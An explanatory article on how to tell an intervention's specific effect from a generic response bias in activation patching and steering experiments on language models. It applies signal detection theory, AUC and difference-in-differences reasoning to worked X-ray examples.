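# Telling specific effects from generic response bias in measurements of model interventions

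## What do patching and steering experiments measure, and what is a generic shift?

Language models are neural networks that predict text, and mechanistic interpretability researchers study the models' internal parts to work out how they do it. Much of the evidence comes from interventions, in which a researcher changes some of the numbers inside a model while it runs and measures the effect on the output. Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with an activation from another run, to see what the output depends on. Steering adds a direction, called the steering vector, to the model's activations to change its behaviour.

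Patching and steering experiments both measure a change in some number at the model's output, but very different events inside the model can produce the same change. The intervention may have had a specific effect, altering how the model handles the content the researcher had in mind. Or it may have caused a generic shift, which alters the output whatever the question is about, for instance by making the model more likely to answer "yes" to anything.

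### From text to a margin

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, give the example of a Llama model that needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model turns each token into a long vector of numbers, and a stack of layers refines that vector step by step. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation. After the last layer, an unembedding step converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

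P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose a model is answering a yes-or-no question and its reply can start with only three tokens: "Yes" with a logit of 2, "No" with a logit of 1, and "The" (as in "The image shows...") with a logit of 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

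Adding 10 to all three logits would multiply every exponential by the same factor and leave the probabilities unchanged. Logits have no absolute scale, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) points out, so a single logit means little by itself, and the differences between logits determine the probabilities. The margin is the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, here 2 − 1 = 1, and does not depend on the logit of "The". Much of the literature calls it the logit difference. It equals the natural logarithm of P(Yes)/P(No), so it is positive whenever the model gives "Yes" a higher probability than "No".

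### Patching, ablation and steering

A patching experiment uses two prompts and three runs. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with two landmarks. In the clean run, the researcher gives the model "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher gives it "The Colosseum is in" and records the output. In the patched run, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", that activation affects which city the model names. Researchers usually repeat the patched run for every layer or attention head and plot the effects across the model.

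With the margin as the measure, Zhang and Nanda put the effect on a scale where 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery:

(patched margin − corrupted margin) / (clean margin − corrupted margin)

If the margin of "Paris" over "Rome" is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

The choice of prompts limits what a patch can reveal. Both prompts here are English sentences about a landmark's location, so the patch cannot pick out parts of the model that deal only with those shared features. The direction of the patch also matters, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the behaviour needs the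 original ones. These tests can give different results. For example, if a component works only when both of its inputs are intact, restoring just one does not restore the behaviour, but corrupting either one breaks it.

Ablation is a cruder method, in which the researcher overwrites an activation with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation) to see where performance drops. Overwriting also removes whatever else the activation carried, such as the language of the prompt, so a drop is harder to attribute to any one piece of content.

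Steering usually starts from contrasting prompts. In contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced, each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answer letters at the end. One letter stands for the behaviour the researchers want more of, the other for its opposite. They record the activation at the answer letter in both versions, subtract, and average the differences over many pairs. While the model generates text, they add the result to its activations at one layer:

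new activation = old activation + multiplier × steering vector

A negative multiplier steers the model in the opposite direction. The subtraction is meant to isolate the behaviour by cancelling everything the paired prompts share, but it also keeps any other difference that is consistent across the pairs. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax and answer format among the features that often differ along with the target concept. One of Panickssery and colleagues' questions asks whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks, with the options "Yes, I consent" and "No, I don't consent". If most of a dataset consisted of such questions, a vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) would also capture plain agreement.

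### The quantities that researchers report

Suppose "Yes" is the right answer in the three-token example, and an intervention raises its logit from 2 to 3 without changing the other two logits.

| Quantity | Meaning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Raw score of one answer | 2 | 3 |
| Margin | Logit of "Yes" minus logit of "No" | 1 | 2 |
| Probability | Softmax share of one answer among all tokens | 0.67 | 0.84 |
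| Cross-entropy loss | Minus the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability; lower is better | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| KL divergence | Distance of the whole output distribution from that of a reference run, here the run without the intervention | 0 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | Share of questions on which the top answer is right | right | right |

KL divergence is a weighted average over tokens. Each token contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability in the reference run to its probability in the changed run, weighted by its reference probability. The result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It does not depend on which answer is right, so it reflects any change in the distribution, good or bad. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between right and wrong, and no answers switch here.

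All six rows describe one event on one question, so they don't show whether the same intervention would also have raised "Yes" on a question where "Yes" is wrong.

### A vector labelled "pneumonia"

A hypothetical model reads a chest X-ray and answers the question "Does this patient have pneumonia?" Researchers take its mean activation on statements that affirm pneumonia, subtract its mean activation on statements that deny it, and call the result a pneumonia vector. When they add this vector to the model's activations, the model answers "Yes" for more of the patients who have the disease.

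The statements that affirm pneumonia are also affirmations, so the vector may encode little more than a tendency to answer "Yes". In that case the model will answer "Yes" for more of the healthy patients too. A test on sick patients alone can't distinguish this from a vector that makes signs of pneumonia count for more. Farina, Esmeraldo and colleagues (2026), who ran an experiment of this kind, warn in *Translating Inference-Time Control to Radiology Vision-Language Models* that a vector with this label "is not guaranteed to encode pneumonia".

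The remedy is to look at the healthy patients as well. Under signal detection theory, a framework for analysing decisions under uncertainty, that comparison gives separate measures of how well the model tells sick patients from healthy ones and how readily it answers "Yes".

### Four kinds of generic shift

A greater readiness to say "yes" is only one way an output can shift regardless of content. The numbers below are invented to show the patterns. Suppose the margin of "Yes" over "No" starts at −0.5 for an X-ray with pneumonia and −2 for a healthy one. The model answers "No" to both, but less firmly for the X-ray with pneumonia.

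| Intervention | Margin, pneumonia | Margin, healthy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −2 |
| Specific effect | +1 | −2 |
| Answer offset of 3 | +2.5 | +1 |
| Rescaling by 3 | −1.5 | −6 |
| Probability moves into "Yes" and "No" | −0.5 | −2 |
| Disruption | +0.2 | +0.4 |

On the pneumonia X-ray alone, the specific effect, the answer offset and the disruption all turn a "No" into a "Yes".

An **answer offset** adds the same amount to the margin on every item. The gap between the two X-rays stays at 1.5, so the model separates them no better than before. Steering near the end of a network tends to produce this pattern because, apart from a normalisation step, the margin is the dot product of the final activation with a fixed direction, the unembedding vector of "Yes" minus that of "No". Adding a steering vector to the final activation therefore adds to the margin the steering strength times the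 vector's dot product with that direction, which is the same for every question. If the vector is added earlier, later layers can combine it with the question's content, so a specific effect is possible but not guaranteed.

Some neurons could also produce an offset. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. If "Yes" is more common than "No" in a model's training text, changing such a neuron's activation by a fixed amount should move the margin by about the same amount on every question.

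A **rescaling** multiplies every margin by the same positive factor. A factor above 1 makes all answers more extreme and a factor below 1 makes them less extreme, but no margin changes sign, so no answer flips. Stolfo and colleagues trace one mechanism to "entropy neurons". Just before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by its spread. Entropy neurons write large values in directions that the unembedding almost ignores. These values have little direct effect on the logits, but they increase the spread, so the division shrinks everything else in the vector. The model becomes less confident while the ranking of tokens stays nearly the same.

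Steering might have a similar effect. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that a vector built to promote correct answers can instead amplify whichever answer the model already favoured, right or wrong. Rescaling by a factor above 1 is the simplest case of their hypothesis. On questions the model mostly gets right, such a vector would appear to promote correct answers.

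**Movement of probability into or out of the allowed answers.** A model can put most of its probability on tokens that the researcher is not scoring. If "The" instead has a logit of 4 in the three-token example, the probability of "Yes" is only 0.11. An intervention that only lowers the logit of "The" to 0 raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.67, although the margin between "Yes" and "No" stays at 1. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, use the term option mass for the total probability on the first tokens of the permitted answers. In the example it rises from 0.16 to 0.91. Many evaluations renormalise, dividing the probability of "Yes" by the sum for "Yes" and "No". This gives 0.73 both before and after the intervention, which hides the change in option mass and the fact that the model was originally likely to write something else. Ordinary changes to a prompt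 can change option mass too. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) observes that listing the answer choices makes a model more likely to use their exact wording, but not necessarily more accurate.

**Disruption** occurs when the intervention damages the computation and the output depends less on the input. Panickssery and colleagues kept their multipliers small because larger ones degraded the text. A patch can also create an unnatural state, even when every number in it comes from a real run. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, so that (r, 0) and (0, r) lie on its edge. A patch that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate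 of (0, r) produces (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. This can be harmless if the later layers ignore the unusual part.

Real interventions can mix all of this. As a rough model, the new margin on an item is

new margin = k × old margin + b + s + e

where k is the rescaling factor, b the answer offset, s the specific effect, which is zero on items without the relevant content, and e the scatter from disruption. One item gives one equation with four unknowns. Movement of probability does not appear in the equation, since the margin ignores every token but two, and a researcher has to measure it separately.

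The same ambiguity arises in concept injection, where researchers add a vector representing a concept to a model's activations and ask the model whether it detects an injected concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two uninteresting explanations for a "yes": the vector may bias the model towards affirmative answers in general, or it may lower the model's confidence in its usual "no".

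### What the distinction means for claims about mechanisms

A generic shift is a real effect of the intervention, and it may be enough for someone who only wants more "yes" answers. It is not enough to support a claim about content, such as the claim that a certain attention head carries the location of the landmark. A head that promotes city names in general would also raise the probability of "Paris" when patched, and so might a patch that only weakened a competing answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which deals with claims about how models explain their own decisions, states the strongest form of this rival hypothesis, which is that any foreign activation would have moved the readout.

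Ruling out a generic shift does not establish the mechanism. An intervention can change exactly the right answers through a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary inputs. Liu and Chen (2026) set out to detect this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. For example, the pneumonia vector might make "Yes" more likely only for sick patients, but through a pathway that is inactive when the unsteered model reads an X-ray. The researchers would have found a specific effect but still not know how the model recognises pneumonia.

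## How does signal detection theory separate sensitivity from response bias?

Signal detection theory grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, and its best-known early account is a 1966 book by the psychologists David Green and John Swets. The theory also helped explain why radiologists sometimes disagreed about the same X-ray, a problem that the president of the Radiological Society of North America had noted in 1949. According to *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999), they disagreed partly because of response bias, with some radiologists reporting disease on less evidence than others.

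### Two distributions and a threshold

The theory assumes that an observer reduces each case to a single number, the evidence, and answers "yes" if that number is above a threshold. X-rays of patients with pneumonia usually give more evidence of the disease than X-rays of healthy patients, but the evidence varies within each group, so the two distributions overlap. The hit rate is the share of the pneumonia group above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the healthy group above it.

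Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the two distributions overlap less.

A researcher who sees only the answers can work back to the distributions by assuming that both are normal (bell-shaped) with the same standard deviation. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For example, z(0.69) is about 0.5, because 69% of a normal distribution lies below the point half a standard deviation above its mean. A hit rate of 0.69 therefore puts the mean of the pneumonia group half a standard deviation above the threshold. A false-alarm rate of 0.31 puts the mean of the healthy group half a standard deviation below it, so the two means are about one standard deviation apart. In general:

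d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. It is 0 if the observer can't tell the groups apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the means. The observer is conservative if c is positive and says "yes" readily if c is negative.

Suppose a model has those rates without steering, and two steering vectors each raise its hit rate to 0.93. The accuracy column assumes equal numbers of sick and healthy patients.

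| Intervention | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0 | 69% |
| Vector A | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.98 | −0.99 | 62% |
| Vector B | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.97 | −0.49 | 81% |

Vector A makes the model answer "yes" more often, whether or not "yes" is correct. It lowers the model's threshold by about one standard deviation and leaves its sensitivity unchanged, apart from rounding. Vector B doubles the model's sensitivity.

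Vector B also changed c, although it did nothing to the healthy patients, because c is measured from the midpoint between the groups, and the midpoint moves up when the pneumonia group does. A change in c is therefore not enough to show a generic shift. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* instead measures the threshold from the mean of the healthy group, which makes it equal to −z(false-alarm rate). By that measure, the threshold stays at 0.50 under vector B and falls to −0.50 under vector A. Authors use the letter c for both quantities, so it is worth checking which one a paper reports.

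Real models can have similar accuracy but opposite criteria. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that tests whether a model knows when to call a software tool. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, averaging their accuracy on examples that need the tool and examples that don't. Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

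Response bias can be optimal, because the best threshold depends on how common the disease is and how bad each kind of error is. If one patient in ten is sick, both kinds of error are equally bad and d' is 1, the best value of c under Landy's formula is ln(9)/1, or about 2.2. An observer with that threshold would detect only about 4% of the sick patients but make the fewest errors overall.

Some papers report β instead of c. β is the height of the signal distribution at the threshold divided by the height of the noise distribution there, where "signal" means the cases whose right answer is "yes". The natural logarithm of β equals c times d', so β can change when only the sensitivity changes.

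### Building an ROC curve from margins

One pair of hit and false-alarm rates describes an observer at a single threshold. An ROC curve plots the observer's hit rate against their false-alarm rate at every threshold. Psychologists usually have to collect confidence ratings to draw one. A five-point scale, for instance, gives four places to divide "yes" from "no", and so four points on the curve.

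With a language model, the margin can serve as the evidence. If the model always answers with whichever of "Yes" and "No" has the higher logit, its threshold is a margin of zero. Suppose its margins are 2, 1, −0.5 and −1.5 on four X-rays with pneumonia, and 0.5, −1, −2 and −3 on four healthy ones. We draw the curve by starting with a threshold above every margin, where both rates are 0, and lowering it past one X-ray at a time.

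| Threshold just below | X-ray it passes | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | pneumonia | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | pneumonia | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | healthy | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | pneumonia | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| −1 | healthy | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| −1.5 | pneumonia | 1 | 0.50 |
| −2 | healthy | 1 | 0.75 |
| −3 | healthy | 1 | 1 |

Each X-ray with pneumonia moves the curve up a step, and each healthy one moves it a step to the right. The area under the curve, or AUC, consists of four columns, each 0.25 wide, with heights of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. Their areas add up to 0.81. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

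The AUC is also the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia has a higher margin than a randomly chosen healthy one. The X-ray with pneumonia has the higher margin in 13 of the 16 possible pairs here, which again gives 0.81.

Adding an answer offset of 1.25 to all eight margins takes the model from two hits and one false alarm to three hits and two false alarms, or from the third row of the table to the fifth. Lowering the threshold to −1.25 and leaving the margins alone would have the same effect. The value of d' stays at 0.67, while c falls from 0.34 to −0.34. The curve and the AUC do not change.

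The AUC depends only on the order of the items, since the order decides whether each step of the ROC curve goes up or to the right. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every margin preserves their order and therefore the AUC. Examples include adding a constant, multiplying by a positive factor, and converting the margin into a renormalised probability of "Yes". The ordinary probability of "Yes" also depends on the logits of all the other tokens, so it can order the items differently from the margin and give a different AUC.

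The AUC can also miss a specific effect, because it depends only on the order of the margins. In the earlier table of generic shifts, the X-ray with pneumonia had the higher margin before any intervention, so the AUC was already at its maximum of 1. The specific effect corrected a wrong answer and doubled the gap between the two X-rays without changing the AUC.

### When the two groups have different spreads

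The formula for d' assumes that both distributions have the same standard deviation. If they don't, moving the threshold changes d' even when the distributions don't change. Suppose the evidence from healthy patients has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the evidence from sick patients has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. With the threshold at 0, the hit rate is 0.84, the false-alarm rate is 0.50 and d' is 1. With the threshold at 2, the rates are 0.50 and 0.02 and d' is 2. A researcher who saw only these rates would conclude that sensitivity had doubled.

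Researchers can detect this by plotting z(hit rate) against z(false-alarm rate) at several thresholds. For normal distributions this plot, called a z-ROC, is a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation of the noise distribution divided by that of the signal distribution. A slope of 1 means equal spreads. In the example the slope is 0.5, because moving the threshold by one standard deviation of the healthy group moves it by only half a standard deviation of the sick group. Estimating the slope requires more than one pair of rates, since each pair gives only one point.

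Once the slope s is known, d_a can replace d':

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

This gives 1.26 at both thresholds in the example, and it equals d' when s is 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, also defines s as the noise spread divided by the signal spread, but prints the formula with s multiplying z(hit rate). That must be a slip, because in the example it would give 0.63 at one threshold and 2.53 at the other. Unequal spreads matter in practice, since Cacioli found slopes below 1 in all three language models tested, though the evidence measured there was the log-probability of the model's answer, not a yes-or-no margin.

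For normal distributions, the AUC is the proportion of the standard normal distribution below d_a/√2, which is about 0.81 in this example.

### Rates of 0 and 1

The value of z is infinite at 0 and 1, so d' has no usable value if a model never gives a false alarm or never misses. The usual remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of items of each kind:

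corrected hit rate = (hits + 0.5) / (signal items + 1)

corrected false-alarm rate = (false alarms + 0.5) / (noise items + 1)

Zhou (2026) needed this correction in *FearCaut-Qwen* for a vision-language model that judges earthquake damage from photographs. The model flagged 10 of 37 unsafe buildings and none of the 28 others. The corrected rates are 10.5/38 and 0.5/29, which give a d' of 1.52 and a c of 1.35. The d' estimate is fragile, since one false alarm would have lowered it to 1.03.

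The main alternative to the log-linear correction changes only the extreme rates, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items. *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two methods on simulated experiments with a known true d'. The log-linear correction was usually less biased and always underestimated d' on average, while the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction.

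Both methods did worse when the simulated observer said "yes" to nearly everything. In one condition with a true d' of 1, a false-alarm rate of 0.95 and 100 trials, the average estimate under the 1/(2N) rule was only 0.56. A strong steering vector can easily make a model say "yes" this often. The correction alone could then make an answer offset that doesn't change sensitivity look like a loss of sensitivity. If the model's margins are available, the AUC avoids this problem because it is computed without z values.

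### Forced choice

In a two-alternative forced-choice task, the observer sees one signal case and one noise case together and says which is which. A tendency to say "yes" does not affect the result, because "yes" is not an option. If the observer picks the case with more evidence, anything that adds the same amount of evidence to both cases cancels out.

The share of correct choices should then equal the AUC of the yes-or-no task, since both are the probability that the signal case has more evidence than the noise case. Acoustics Today (2021) explains that the proof in Green and Swets's book does not depend on the shape of the distributions. If the distributions are normal with equal spreads and d' is 0.99, the observer should choose correctly 76% of the time.

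Another bias can replace the original one. Landy points out that when the two cases come one after the other, people often favour one position. A language model might similarly prefer the first X-ray, or the letter A. The remedy is to present each pair in both orders. If the preference adds the same amount to the margin of "first" over "second" in both orders, subtracting one margin from the other removes it.

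A model may also process two X-rays in one prompt differently from a single X-ray, so the results need not match those of the yes-or-no task. Cacioli compared a four-way forced choice with a measure based on the log-probability of the model's own answers. Sensitivity averaged 1.9 units of d' higher in the forced-choice task. Two of the three models scored close to the ceiling in that task, which makes their d' values imprecise.

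### Where the spread comes from in a language model

Landy distinguishes external variation in the evidence, such as differences between one foggy street and another, from internal variation, such as nerve cells responding differently to an identical image. Human observers have both, but a language model with deterministic decoding, which always takes the most probable token, has only external variation. The same prompt gives the same margin every time, so all the spread in margins comes from differences between items.

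This changes what d' means. A person's d' can describe how reliably they detect one particular faint tone over many trials. A deterministic model has no d' for a single X-ray, so its d' describes how far apart the average X-ray with pneumonia and the average healthy X-ray lie, compared with how much X-rays of the same kind differ from one another.

d' therefore depends on both the model and the set of questions. Replacing a varied set of X-rays with a more uniform one can raise d' without changing the model, so measurements before and after an intervention should use the same items. An intervention can also raise d' without moving the group averages further apart, by reducing the spread of margins within each group.

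Researchers can read a model's evidence directly, which they can't do with a human subject. They can therefore calculate d' from the means and standard deviations of the margins instead of inferring it from hits and false alarms. Margins also show differences that don't appear in the answers. Dong and colleagues built pairs of questions about the same tool in opposite situations, such as using a humidifier in a very dry room and in a dangerously wet one. Two models might answer "Yes" to both questions. A model with nearly the same margin each time isn't responding to the state of the room, while one with a higher margin for the dry room can tell the difference but has a low threshold for answering "Yes".

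Signal detection theory can be applied to a language model without assuming that the model weighs evidence as a person does. Cacioli calls this use of the theory "functional, not literal". The theory splits performance into sensitivity and response bias, and a threshold of zero on the margin follows from how decoding works.

Sampling reintroduces trial noise. If the model samples "Yes" or "No" according to their probabilities, it answers "Yes" 73% of the time at a margin of 1 and 27% of the time at a margin of −1. If every X-ray with pneumonia has a margin of 1 and every healthy one has a margin of −1, the sampled answers give a d' of 1.23. Multiplying the margins by 3 changes the percentages to 95% and 5% and raises d' to 3.34. Rescaling therefore looks like a gain in sensitivity when answers are sampled, even though it flips no answers under deterministic decoding.

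### The logistic version

Replacing the normal distribution with the very similar logistic distribution gives a version of the theory that fits language models especially well. In place of z it uses the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers, the log-odds of "Yes" are exactly the margin. For an X-ray with pneumonia and a healthy one, the two measures become

logistic sensitivity = pneumonia margin − healthy margin

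logistic criterion = −½ (pneumonia margin + healthy margin)

An answer offset b cancels out of the sensitivity and lowers the criterion by exactly b. The same holds for larger sets of items if the researcher averages the margins in each group first. Applied to the two X-rays from the earlier table of generic shifts, the formulas give:

| Intervention | Pneumonia margin | Healthy margin | Logistic sensitivity | Logistic criterion |
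|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Answer offset of 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −1.75 |
| Specific effect | 1 | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rescaling by 3 | −1.5 | −6 | 4.5 | 3.75 |

The offset changes only the criterion. Rescaling multiplies both measures by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 0.83. The sensitivity in this table therefore can't by itself distinguish a specific effect from a rescaling, although the AUC can if it is not already at its ceiling.

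An offset has the same effect in the normal version, except that c falls by b divided by the standard deviation of the margins. The two versions give similar numbers. *Functions for traditional and multilevel approaches to signal detection theory* gives d' as roughly 0.6 times the logistic sensitivity, except at extreme rates, and Swets notes that ordinary amounts of data can't distinguish the two versions' predicted ROC curves. They do differ for the rates under vector A, where d' is almost the same as without steering but the logistic sensitivity rises from 1.60 to 1.79.

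The logistic version also extends to evidence that comes in degrees. Dong and colleagues gave each question a score from −3 to 3 for how much the proposed action would help, then fitted a curve to each model's answers:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (score − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the score at which the model is equally likely to answer "Yes" or "No". The margin in this equation is a × (score − τ), so an answer offset b lowers τ by b/a and does not change a. If a is 0.5 and τ is 2, an offset of 1 lowers τ to 0. The same offset would move τ only half as far in a model with twice the slope, so τ is hard to compare between models with different sensitivities.

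In all of these versions, the criterion includes every influence that favours one answer regardless of the evidence. Dong and colleagues separated two such influences, caution about acting and a preference for the word "No", by also asking questions in reverse. For example, they asked whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "No" favoured acting. Most of the models they tested this way still favoured acting only when the evidence was strong. In four others, the apparent caution came almost entirely from the preference for "No".

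## Which metrics count a generic shift as a specific effect?

Suppose a model judges whether each X-ray in a large set shows pneumonia, and half of them do. Its margin of "Yes" over "No" averages −1 on the pneumonia X-rays and −3 on the healthy ones. The margins in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The model tells the groups apart well, with a d' of 2, but it answers "No" for almost all the X-rays because both averages are below zero. A researcher then tries four interventions.

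| Intervention | Mean margin, pneumonia | Mean margin, healthy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Answer offset of 2 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rescaling by 2 | −2 | −6 | 2 |
| Rise of 2 in the logits of both answers | −1 | −3 | 1 |
| Specific effect of 2 | +1 | −3 | 1 |

The rise in both answers doesn't change any margin, so it changes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" only if other tokens have some of the probability. For that row, we assume the model starts with half its probability on other openings, such as "The image shows". In the other rows, "Yes" and "No" share all of it.

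The answer offset and the specific effect produce different results only on the healthy X-rays, and some metrics fail to separate the two even when the researcher includes those X-rays.

### Single logits and margins

The logit of "Yes" rises by 2 both under the specific effect and when both answers rise together. Centring the logits so that they average zero over the vocabulary removes a rise shared by all tokens, but it barely reduces a rise confined to the two answers, because the average is taken over tens of thousands of tokens.

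A single logit can also fail to show an answer offset. Adding 2 to the logit of "Yes" and subtracting 2 from the logit of "No" both raise the margin by 2, but the second change leaves the "Yes" logit where it was. The margin reflects either offset in full, while a shared rise cancels in the subtraction. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda trust the margin most when metrics disagree. They still advise checking the two answers separately, because the margin can improve when the right answer gains or when the wrong one loses, and different mechanisms may be responsible.

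Questions with more than two answers need a broader version of the margin. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) patches a model that states its confidence as one of ten classes, and measures the logit of the original class minus the mean logit of the other nine. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead compares the change in the right answer's logit with the change in the mean logit of all four options, including the right one. If the comparison is a subtraction, the result is three quarters of what it would be with the right answer left out of the mean, so the choice affects only the scale.

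Both versions remove a rise shared by all the options, but not an offset towards one option. Averaging over rivals also means the metric can rise when the original class has not gained on its strongest rival. For example, lowering one low-scoring class by 9 logits raises the ten-class metric by 1.

Doubling every margin lowers the average margin on pneumonia X-rays from −1 to −2, which looks like harm, but raises the margin on those the model already gets right, which looks like an improvement. Many patching studies average the margin only over questions the model answers correctly, which tends to make rescaling by a factor greater than 1 look like support for the right answer.

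The scale of log-odds can differ greatly between real models. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base language models with their instruction-tuned versions. Among texts of the same class, the log-odds of the answer had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the instruction-tuned ones. The paper also tests prompts that state how common each class is. With one wording, this information moved the log-odds by 0.16 in the base version of Gemma 3 4B and by 5.61 in the instruction-tuned version. Some of that gap reflects the larger scale of the instruction-tuned model's log-odds, so it is not direct evidence that this model gives more weight to the stated frequency. Comparing one steering vector's effect in two models has the same problem.

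### Probability and saturation

When "Yes" and "No" are the only answers, the probability of "Yes" depends on the margin alone:

P(Yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−margin))

This curve is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. A small change in the margin changes the probability P by about P × (1 − P) times that change. This factor is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but about 0.01 when P is 0.99. Adding 2 to the margin raises P(Yes) by 46 percentage points from a margin of −1, by 22 points from −3, and by less than 1 point from −7.

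The flat ends can hide large effects. *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023), which studies how Llama 2 suppresses a correct answer that its instructions forbid, avoids probabilities for this reason. Increasing a token's logit by 9.22 can raise its probability from 99% to 99.9999%, a change of less than one percentage point. Using the logarithm of the probability solves the problem only at the low end. Near 1, the logarithm is as flat as the probability, and it changes by just 0.01 in this example.

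Wang and colleagues used the log-odds of the right answer instead. They prove that adding an amount to one token's logit, with the others fixed, adds exactly the same amount to that token's log-odds. However, the log-odds compare the answer with every other token in the vocabulary, so they still rise when the logits of both answers rise together. In the X-ray example, this raises the log-odds of "Yes" on the average pneumonia X-ray from −1.86 to −1.17, although the margin stays at −1.

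Saturation makes an answer offset look selective. The offset of 2 raises the probability of "Yes" by 0.46 on the average pneumonia X-ray but by only 0.22 on the average healthy one, because the healthy X-rays start further down the curve, where it is flatter. If the healthy X-rays had a margin of −9, the same offset would change their probability by less than 0.001, and the researcher might conclude that it had no effect on them. A control question with an obvious answer is therefore a weak control if the researcher measures probabilities, which matters especially in concept injection experiments.

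Probabilities carry information that margins lack. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) patched models answering multiple-choice questions and plotted both logits and probabilities. The logits revealed parts of the model that push an answer below average, an effect that is hard to see once the answer's probability is near zero. The probabilities distinguished changes in the answer letters from trends across the vocabulary and made models with different logit scales easier to compare.

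### Difference in differences

Difference in differences, a method borrowed from economics, is an obvious way to remove a generic shift. It subtracts the change on control items that the intervention should not affect from the change on the target items. Here the pneumonia X-rays are the targets and the healthy ones are the controls.

On margins, the method removes an answer offset completely. The offset gives 2 − 2 = 0 and the specific effect gives 2 − 0 = 2. Rescaling defeats it. Doubling takes the pneumonia average from −1 to −2, a change of −1, and the healthy average from −3 to −6, a change of −3. The difference in differences is −1 − (−3) = 2, exactly the value for the specific effect. For any rescaling factor k, it equals

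(k − 1) × (mean target margin − mean control margin)

so rescaling has no influence only if the two groups start with the same average margin. In this example, the separate changes expose the problem, since the target margin went down. With targets that started above zero, both the target margin and the difference in differences would have risen.

A difference in differences calculated on probabilities does not even remove an offset. The offset raises the probability by 0.46 for the pneumonia X-rays and 0.22 for the healthy ones, which leaves a difference in differences of about 0.24 even though there is no specific effect. The result is larger when calculated on the rates of "Yes" answers. The offset raises the hit rate from 0.16 to 0.84 and the false-alarm rate from 0.001 to 0.16, so the difference in differences is 0.53, compared with 0.68 for the real specific effect.

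Psychologists have long faced the same problem. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory experiment with two amounts of learning and two delays before the test. The longer delay lowered recall by 0.16 after more learning and by 0.30 after less learning. The delay could have reduced an underlying memory strength by the same amount in both conditions, with the curve from strength to recall producing the difference. The recall scores therefore don't establish that well-learned memories fade more slowly. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* adds that a nonlinear change of scale can remove some interactions.

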